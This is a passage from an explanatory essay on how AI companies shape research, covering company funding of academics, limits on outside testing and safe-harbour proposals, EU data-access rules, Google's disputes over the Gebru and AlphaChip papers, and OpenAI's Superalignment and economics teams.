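Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the 2018 staff walkout at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal, calls the wider problem capture. Her essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues that AI advanced in the 2010s mainly because a few companies had enormous amounts of data and computing power, and less because of better ideas. Academics who want to work on the most advanced systems therefore need something from those companies, such as a grant, a joint appointment or computing time, and so have a reason not to offend them. Whittaker compares this to the American military's influence over science during the Cold War. In her view, even a public computing service might not help much if the government rents the machines from the same companies.

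In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how far company money had spread, using the tobacco industry as a guide to what to look for. From 1954, American cigarette makers paid for university research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous and preferred studies that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The money made the industry look responsible and gave it influence over universities. It also influenced which questions scientists studied and helped the industry find academics who would speak for it.

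Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding from technology companies can serve the same four purposes. They searched the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies.

| Professors | Had received company funding, among those whose funding was known |
|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) |
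| Those with at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) |

Another 16 ethics authors had published too little about their funding to be classified, so the true share among all the ethics authors could be from 39% to 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and student funding, they found a financial link for 32 of the 33 authors they could classify.

The share is the same for ethics authors as for AI professors in general, which suggests that companies were funding AI researchers of every kind rather than singling out ethicists. That doesn't remove the conflict of interest. But the count gives one small award from years ago the same weight as a grant that keeps a whole laboratory running, and it can't show that anybody changed a conclusion. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence academics. The tobacco industry's motives came out only because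 lawsuits exposed its documents, and the Abdallas had no such documents for technology companies. They think the money distorts research anyway, because applicants adjust their proposals to what a funder is likely to approve. They propose requiring financial independence of anyone who claims to study how these companies' technology affects society.

Even academics who take no company money face some of the pressure. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, points out that public funders often favour applicants with industrial partners, that many doctoral students want company jobs, and that company employees help choose the papers at the main conferences. Kirkham proposes that universities stop treating company funding as a sign of merit. He also proposes fast review for papers that might expose wrongdoing, with paid reviewers if necessary, because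 a long delay can do as much damage as a rejection.

Kirkham also suggests that conferences might refuse papers from companies that censor their researchers. This could put pressure on an employer that recruits by promising publication, but it would harm the researchers first. If Norvel blocked one paper, the conference would also refuse a paper from a colleague who had won permission to publish.

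### What outsiders cannot see

Critical research from outside a company is probably more feasible than Abdalla and Abdalla suggest. They concede that it is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets. But if a university researcher could get an account at a clinic that uses the chatbot, she could repeat the Norvel study. She could write 1,000 questions about symptoms, each in fluent and in poor English, put all 2,000 versions to the chatbot, and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which version prompted them. Because both versions of a question describe the same illness, she could tell whether poor English itself leads to worse advice, which the insider's paper could not establish.

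She would have much more trouble with other questions.

| Question | University researcher | Norvel researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Does poor English itself make the advice worse? | Can test it with matched questions | Can run the same test |
| How often do real patients get dangerous advice? | Can't tell without their conversations | Can count, if the product team hands them over |
| What causes the fault? | Has to guess from the answers | Can inspect the hidden instructions and the training data |
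| Will the next version have it? | Has to wait for the release | Can test it beforehand |
| Can she publish? | Yes, but Norvel may close her account | Only if Norvel agrees or her contract lets her |

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that rigorous testing of general-purpose models often requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, the version from before safety training, and a copy that won't change during the study. Companies rarely give outsiders access to these. Researchers can get them from models with downloadable weights, but the results may not hold for the products most people use. Stanford HAI's directors add that universities lack the computing power, data and software engineers needed to work on large models.

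Companies offer researchers free credits and special access, but they choose who gets them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, and say that people without connections might never get an answer. A critic who relies on credits also knows that the company may not renew them.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* includes a survey of its members, who take no money from Big Tech. Among the AI researchers surveyed, 72% named a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. 55% of researchers thought their personal safety was getting worse, and some described subpoenas from AI companies or threats of deportation. The Coalition's announcement, published on 27 October, doesn't give the number of respondents. The Coalition's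 members joined a group that campaigns for access, so they may be more frustrated than other outsiders. According to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, the previous year's edition drew on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries. Of these, 60% struggled to get the information they needed and 85% called lack of resources their biggest challenge. The questions seem to have differed between the two years, so the figures don't show a trend.

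The Coalition's members also describe funding cuts by the US government and by foundations that fear its retaliation. They say the remaining funders are often close to Silicon Valley and prefer to support work on speculative future threats rather than present harms such as biased decisions. This is partly a disagreement about which dangers matter most, and many AI researchers take the future threats seriously. But the members' account supports Gebru's worry that an institute that refuses company money still has to please its other funders.

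### Safe harbours for outside testing

Even a test that requires only an ordinary account can get a researcher into trouble. Developers' terms of service typically forbid users from getting a model to produce banned content, which is what many safety tests do. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced other people's work. It also warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

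A company might also sue under American laws against hacking or bypassing technical protections. OpenAI described the New York Times' testing of ChatGPT as "hacking" when it tried to get parts of the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed, as Goldman recounts in *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'*.

Longpre and colleagues therefore ask developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, would give them a transparent appeal if it did, and would not limit research because the results might hurt its interests. In return, testers would report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

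In their existing policies on security research, Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves the decision about whether a tester acted in good faith, so either could have withdrawn protection from a tester who embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or having independent reviewers hear appeals.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope stayed unclear. But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any developer can adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*,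 it covers safety problems and unexpected behaviour as well as security holes, but it is voluntary. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover a study of bad medical advice.

A safe harbour would protect the university researcher's 2,000 questions, but it would not give her access to any patient conversations or let her see the next version early.

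### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Companies can also take back access they once gave. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to make access compulsory for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

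The article has separate routes for public and internal data. Since 2023, researchers have been able to apply to the company itself for public data, such as posts anyone can read. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. This route offers little to researchers studying chatbots, because chatbot conversations are private.

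To get internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company is based, usually Ireland, decides whether to approve her as a "vetted researcher". She must show that she has no commercial interest in the work, that she can keep the data secure, and that she needs the data to study a systemic risk to the EU, a category that includes discrimination and harm to children. She must also commit to publishing her results free of charge. If she is approved, the regulator sends the company a formal request. The company may object that the request would expose trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. On paper, this gives an outsider more than any voluntary scheme does, because the company chooses neither the researcher nor the question.

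The process for requesting platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act has so far delivered almost nothing to researchers. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied that day for data from TikTok and learned on 19 February that it had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its independence from commercial interests (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received data, though a Commission official said the process was improving (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference that regulators had still not approved any application (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

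Some of this is probably the slowness of a new system, but two problems may last. First, a researcher has to specify data that she has never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that outsiders may know too little to make a precise request. An insider would know which table to ask for. Second, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers often need data to win a grant, and need a grant to get through the long application for data.

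The first real test for AI is close, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. A vetted researcher might then ask for data on how ChatGPT answers medical questions from people who write poor English. Regulators still have to work out how far a rule for search engines applies to a chatbot's other uses. The law probably won't give anyone access to unreleased models, and a company of Norvel's size would fall far below the threshold.

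### Whether access is worth the control

Until such laws work, critical researchers have to choose between greater access inside a company and greater freedom to speak outside it. Some outside evaluators compromise by accepting access under a contract that gives the company some control.

Suppose an insider at Norvel finds ten serious faults in a year and may publish three, while a university researcher finds four and publishes all of them. Norvel's patients are better off with the insider if the company quietly repairs the other seven, but the outsider has probably done more good if it ignores them. Readers can also trust the outsider's four findings more, because Norvel may have allowed the insider to publish only the three it found least embarrassing.

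Supporters of outside research add that internal critics can give a company a reputation it hasn't earned. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a similar complaint about the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2016. Some participants concluded that its university and civil-liberties members had no power and mainly made it look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

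Supporters of inside research answer that Norvel needs a researcher in the post to find the ten faults in the first place. Experience hasn't settled the matter. Gebru and Whittaker both worked at Google and now argue for independence from companies like it, while Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised AI developers in public and went on working at Anthropic.

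## Did Google's promised changes to research review last?

Google is the best test so far of whether an AI company keeps its promises about research. In February 2021, less than three months after Timnit Gebru left, its executives promised to change how the company reviewed papers and handled departures. They also reorganised its ethics research. The press reported many of the details, so outsiders can compare the promises with what followed.

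### One paper and two departures

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Gebru and her co-authors, surveyed known problems with large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. Google already used such a model in its search engine. The paper passed internal review and was submitted to a conference. In late November 2020 a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several colleagues, according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. By Gebru's account, it contained no specific edits and described the paper as too bleak.

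Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer, called parts of that email inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager, and ended Gebru's employment. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Each account has some basis, because Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, but Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed.

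Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, said the paper was below standard and its authors had not followed the approval process. He also objected that it discussed harms without mentioning work to reduce them. That could be a fair criticism of a survey, but authors can fix such a gap in an afternoon. Gebru had written six pages asking, among other things, how she might revise the paper.

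Three weeks after Gebru left Google, Reuters reported that the company had added another layer of review in about June 2020. According to the story, which Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of "sensitive topics". These included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review, but it found three papers that authors had softened at the company's request.

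| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's | Raised concerns that they can promote disinformation and discriminatory results | Said they can promote accurate information and fairness |
| Understanding foreign languages | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Said the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations |
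| Private data that a language model can reveal | Described possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | Left out the legal risks |

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the paper on private data, complained about the lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* lists some of them. The lawyers wanted "considerations" instead of "concerns" and "risks" instead of "dangers". They also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and to remove the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content.

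A company has an understandable reason to stop its staff from writing that it may have broken the law, since an opponent could quote that sentence in court. Changing "dangers" to "risks" matters little by itself. But deleting a finding keeps a result from readers, and the change to the recommendation paper nearly reversed its meaning.

The ethics team had already asked for stronger protection. On 16 December 2020 it wrote to management that its research must be able to challenge Google's short-term interests, according to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). The team wanted a public commitment to academic integrity, an apology to Gebru, an offer of a more senior job for her, and Kacholia's removal from its chain of command.

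Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, then lost her job too. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had written a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules and taken "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", according to VentureBeat. If she did take colleagues' private data, Google had a legitimate reason to act. But outsiders have not seen the files, and she had recently criticised Gebru's treatment in an email to the company, so colleagues could easily suspect retaliation. A better publication rule would not have protected her, because Google's stated reasons did not involve a paper.

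### Eight promises

Google announced most of its changes on 18 and 19 February 2021. On the first day, it put ten teams, including Gebru's old one, under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering who would report to Dean. Kacholia would no longer oversee the ethics researchers, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune. The next day, hours before Mitchell's dismissal, Dean apologised to staff in a memo and listed further changes, which appear in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*. Google had also finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure but declined to disclose the findings.

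Executives made more promises at a staff meeting that day, and Reuters obtained a recording. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that a questionnaire would help scientists judge a project's risks and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify its rules. In May, Croak said Google would double its ethics research staff to 200.

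Two later accounts help show what happened: Google's own *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) and Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (June 2022), which draws on interviews with current and former staff.

| Promise | Date and source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ethics teams under one leader and remove Kacholia from their chain of command | 18 February 2021, Croak's announcement and Fortune | Google created the new organisation, and Croak still led it in June 2022 |
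| Tie vice-presidents' pay partly to diversity goals | 19 February 2021, Dean's memo in Axios | Outsiders can't easily check individual pay terms |
| Streamline the publication process | Same memo | Google said it had "updated" the process, but a former researcher still found it arduous |
| Add staff who work on keeping employees | Same memo | Google said it had more than doubled the team |
| Adopt new procedures for sensitive departures | Same memo | Google said it had appointed specialists to review some of them |
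| Introduce a risk questionnaire by the end of June | 19 February 2021, staff meeting in Silicon UK | Teams were already trying it in February, but its later use is unclear |
| Clarify the sensitive-topics rules | Same meeting | A former researcher said things remained unclear |
| Double the ethics staff to 200 and raise its funding | May 2021, Croak in Tech Brew | Google said the team was "growing to 200 experts", but a former researcher said it had not doubled |

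The change to publication review matters most for research independence, but Google described it in half a sentence, saying it had updated the process "to increase consistency and transparency". It did not explain what reviewers now did differently. When Tech Brew asked in 2022 whether Google had changed the process yet, the company declined to say, even though it had already announced the change in a published report. The spokesperson may only have been cautious, but the refusal left researchers outside Google without confirmation of the change.

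Alex Hanna, a former senior researcher on the ethics team, told Tech Brew that review was "arbitrary" and depended heavily on the reviewer, which contradicts the claim of greater consistency. Hanna had left in February 2022 to join Gebru's institute, so she had no reason to flatter Google but couldn't describe later changes. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who still worked in the division, said Google was "heading in the right direction" on AI ethics generally. He also said that other parts of the company did not have to seek the division's advice. He wasn't discussing the review of papers, so his comments don't rebut Hanna's complaint.

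The headcount is hard to judge because Google was also moving teams around. Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, said it had begun with five or six teams, while Google's report said "dozens" and press reports said ten. Google also moved its accessibility team elsewhere. If the organisation began with 100 people, hired 20, and took in 80 from other departments, Google could truthfully say that it had doubled to 200, although the company would have only 20 more people working on the subject. Google refused to give Tech Brew any figures for staff or funding, and Croak had never set a deadline.

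### The chip-design rebuttal

Google's review process faced a harder test in November 2021, when several employees asked to publish a paper that contradicted research by Dean and other colleagues.

The dispute concerned computer chips. Engineers have to decide where to place a chip's large blocks, such as memory, and a poor layout needs longer wires and can make the chip slower. Dean's colleagues Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led a project that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score, to train an AI system to place the blocks. In June 2021 they reported in *Nature* that the system could produce layouts at least as good as human experts' in under six hours. Google later named it AlphaChip.

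Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, had to assess whether Google could sell the method. His account comes mainly from his lawsuit against the company, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023). He says his team's experiments did not support the claim that AlphaChip was clearly superior. Simulated annealing, a decades-old rival method, makes random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. In a March 2021 comparison, both methods reached similar results on most blocks, but simulated annealing did better on crowded ones and ran faster. Chatterjee adds that a member of the AlphaChip team reproduced those results.

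Chatterjee told managers that Google might be defrauding a company with which it was negotiating a $120 million cloud deal. In April 2021 Google gave him a written warning for unprofessionally making "uncredible claims" of fraud and misconduct, and lowered his performance rating. He and his co-authors then wrote their rebuttal, "Stronger Baselines".

They requested permission to publish on about 1 November 2021. Jay Yagnik, a vice-president, set up a special committee, chaired by Jon Orwant, to decide. Orwant and Yagnik both reported up to Dean, who had co-written the paper being challenged. Chatterjee complained that the committee was not independent, but he says Yagnik refused to create another. On 23 March 2022, after 142 days, the committee refused publication. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and its parent company's board. Google dismissed him that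 month.

Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) give a different account in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They write that the committee found the rebuttal's experiments did not support its conclusions. They say they gave the committee short programs that produced much better results for AlphaChip than the rebuttal reported, and that another Google team had reproduced the original findings. They say Chatterjee admitted to a company investigator that he had no evidence of fraud. He denies saying this. The two sides also disagree about when the committee made its decision, which the researchers date to February.

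Outside experts did not settle the technical dispute. Markov (2023) argued in *The False Dawn* that the method was slower than standard commercial software and gave worse results. Goldie and colleagues replied that he had not disclosed helping to write the rejected rebuttal, and that he worked for a company that sells competing tools. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system and found no consistent advantage over older methods. Goldie and colleagues objected that the team had skipped the necessary training on earlier chips and used too little computing power. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), the team added the training and more computing power but still found no consistent advantage. *Nature* also investigated, and in 2024 it let the paper stand with an addendum.

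The committee may have been right about the rebuttal's experiments, and a company has no duty to put its name on a paper it believes is wrong. But Google could have let the authors publish the rebuttal without its affiliation and released a reply, so that chip designers could compare the two. Someone leaked a draft anyway after Chatterjee's dismissal.

The procedure is easier to criticise. The committee's chairman worked under one of the *Nature* paper's authors, although Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent and perhaps none of its members had worked on the paper. Yagnik also had to set up the committee for this one dispute, which suggests that Google still had no standing appeal panel nine months after promising to improve review. Chatterjee alleges that the *Nature* paper did not go through the normal approval process before its authors submitted it in November 2020. If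 so, Google let Dean's own project avoid a procedure that, a few weeks later, he publicly faulted Gebru for not following.

Chatterjee also alleges that one of his co-authors lost a promotion after spending considerable time on the rebuttal, and that the manager who delivered the news had co-written the *Nature* paper. If this is true, a fairer committee would have solved only part of the problem, because a manager could still punish people for writing an unpublished paper.

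### What the lawsuit can decide

Chatterjee sued in May 2022. Google called the matter "a disagreement between scientists" and asked the court to dismiss it. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed his whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google had earlier won dismissal of other claims. The ruling did not establish that Google had retaliated, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they could support a legal claim. No verdict or settlement appears to have been made public since.

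Even if Chatterjee won completely, his case might do little for the right to publish. His complaint challenges the warning and the dismissal, and expressly does not treat Google's refusal to publish the rebuttal as an unlawful act against him. To use California's whistleblower law, he had to argue that he had reasonably suspected fraud, the same accusation that had led to his warning. A researcher who merely thought a colleague's results were wrong would have had a much weaker case.

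### DeepMind's stricter rules

In 2023 Google merged Google Brain, where Gebru had worked, with DeepMind. By 2025 the combined company, Google DeepMind, had made publishing harder. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that it did so to protect its lead over competitors, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

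DeepMind's new rules imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, and required several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Two people told the Financial Times that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, today (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). Some papers could not be published at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

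A six-month wait is fairly easy to defend for a paper about a new training method, especially since the wait has an end date, but it would be much harder to defend for a study of faults in a chatbot people already use.

The scientists also said that Google had held back work in which its models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Anyone with access to two public chatbots can compare them, so a comparison need not reveal any secrets. Google also reportedly withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Perhaps it feared that OpenAI would publish research on weaknesses in Google's. Whatever the reason, users would be worse off if each company knew about faults in the other's products and neither published them.

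These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous people at a company with many researchers, so they can't show how often the rules stopped a paper. No later revision of the rules appears to be public. The argument in late 2026 over DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause was about criticism of Google and did not change publication review.

### Broken, lapsed or impossible to check

Google kept its promise to reorganise the ethics teams. By its own account, it also hired retention staff and appointed specialists to review sensitive departures. None of these changes reduced an executive's power to stop a paper. The specialists may have reviewed Chatterjee's dismissal a year later, but if they did, Google has not said what they concluded.

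It is hard to prove that Google broke any of the eight promises, mainly because it worded them loosely. The strongest case is its plan to double the ethics staff. Hanna said flatly that this had not happened, but she left only nine months after Croak announced the plan, and Google could have said that the work was continuing. The promise of clearer rules on sensitive topics is the next most likely to have been broken, though the evidence is again mostly Hanna's account, and Google has not commented.

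The promise of a simpler publication process seems not to have lasted, at least for the researchers who joined DeepMind. Johnson had said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Even if that was true in 2021, DeepMind's researchers later faced more approvals. Google merged the division, and managers there wrote stricter rules for a more competitive market, so Google did not have to announce that it was withdrawing the promise. Researchers who had relied on it had no contract to enforce.

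Nobody outside Google can check whether the questionnaire reached every team, how much the ethics budget grew, or whether pay rules changed vice-presidents' behaviour. The company could settle most of the argument about research by releasing a few records:

- The sensitive-topics rules and the questionnaire, with the date of every revision.
- Yearly figures on submissions, edits, delays and refusals since 2019, with papers about faults in Google's products counted separately.
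- The number of ethics researchers each year under one definition, with new hires counted separately from transfers.
- The number of papers under embargo, and how many appeared when the six months ended.
- The committee's full reasons for rejecting "Stronger Baselines", and AlphaChip's results on public test designs. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks, but they did not provide them.

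Competitors would learn very little from most of these, which are counts or procedures, but the counts would need careful interpretation. Suppose Google refused 2% of ordinary papers and 20% of papers about faults in its products. It might be suppressing criticism, or the critical papers might be worse. Google could ask outside scientists, under a confidentiality agreement, to grade a random sample from both groups without telling them which papers it had refused. If it had refused critical papers far more often than ordinary papers with the same grades, it could no longer attribute the difference to quality.

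## What became of separate ethics, safety and economics teams?

When Google reorganised its ethics researchers in 2021, it gave them a new leader, but the executives above her still controlled the researchers' budget, jobs and papers. A firewall is meant to remove that control. AI companies have set up many teams with separate names and well-known leaders, but most of those described here had little protection when the company's priorities changed, and most no longer exist.

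### What a firewall needs

If Norvel wanted its patient-harm group to survive a bad result, the group would need at least four protections.

- **Its own budget.** Norvel commits the money for three years, so a manager can't answer an unwelcome finding by cutting next quarter's salaries.
- **A reporting line to the board.** The group's leader answers to directors who don't run the chatbot business. They set her pay, and only they can close the group.
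- **Protected computing power.** The group gets a fixed number of hours on Norvel's machines each month, and the product team can't borrow them before a launch.
- **Safeguards on dismissal.** Before Norvel dismisses or reassigns a member, it gives her the charge in writing and lets her answer it, and someone outside her management chain decides.

These protections guard against actions that publication rules mostly don't prevent, such as denying a team resources or closing it. They don't include a right to publish, so a group with all four could still send its findings only to the directors. It would also need something like the 60-day clause.

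A useful way to tell if a team has this kind of protection is to ask whether the head of chatbot sales could halve its resources and whose permission he would need, since an organisation chart won't show this.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem.

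The company disbanded the team ten months later, days after both leaders announced they were leaving, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to 20%. The team received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

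The promise was vague enough that even this might not have broken it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise could have meant any of the following.

| Reading | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units a year | 20 units |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 units a year | 5 units |
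| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 or 2 units a year | 14 to 17 units |

The reported 1% to 2% would fit the last reading, but OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year. It had also promised the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligence and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and it doesn't seem to have published figures that would settle the matter.

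Still, a company that intended to keep its promise would have had little reason to repeatedly refuse the team's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, the kind of influence a firewall is supposed to make unnecessary. He never came back to work after Altman's return.

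Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a scientific reason for changing course, saying they wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable view, and the team had managed to publish one paper, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. But the executives who allocated the team's chips also needed chips for products. A better promise would have specified a number of chip-hours per quarter, defined which work counted towards it, and required somebody outside the research division to publish the total.

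### AGI Readiness and the limits on publishing

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on preparing itself and the world for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says that so many people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important.

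His account is useful because he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He said he was also leaving because he wanted more time for research and fewer conflicts of interest, and because he had already told the executives and directors most of what he thought they should do. He could not say which reason mattered most, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. He did not describe any particular paper that the company had stopped.

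Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, told Fortune (2024) more bluntly that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish. If he was right, the danger is that lobbyists, who judge a paper by its effect on legislators, could block an accurate one.

Unlike most researchers, Brundage had a board that listened to him, but OpenAI still moved his team's members to other teams when he left. The economists, who had been on his team until recently, were about to get a new manager.

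### The economists who worked for global affairs

The new boss was Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would lead research on AI's economic impacts and on how to share its benefits widely. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, a political strategist known for handling scandals. This arrangement is close to the opposite of a firewall, because a study finding that AI destroys jobs would go up to the executive responsible for persuading governments that AI is good for the economy.

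Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported that he had concluded it was difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, and that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures.

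Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruptions as well as benefits (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

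The company's reply doesn't contradict the complaint, because a team can publish more papers each year and still drop the unwelcome ones. The team did publish serious work. Cunningham co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the nonprofit evaluator where he now works. But the team also reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, and readers can't judge how representative that finding is without knowing which other studies the team began.

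A later report named some of them. In spring 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in the New York Times that, according to anonymous sources, Lehane had stopped or sidelined five projects. Saunders, in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, lists their subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and rural areas
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
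- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That preference for practical work might justify dropping a forecast for 2050, but it applies less well to the gap between men and women, which OpenAI could measure from its own records. Saunders suspects that the company had produced forecasts and withheld them, but the published accounts don't establish how far any of the five projects had progressed.

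Sun's sources also described a rule that OpenAI would not publish findings about a problem until it had a solution. A short delay of this kind protects people when the problem is a security hole, but the rule makes little sense for unemployment. The solution there might be a tax or a training scheme that only a government can provide, and legislators can't design one without the data.

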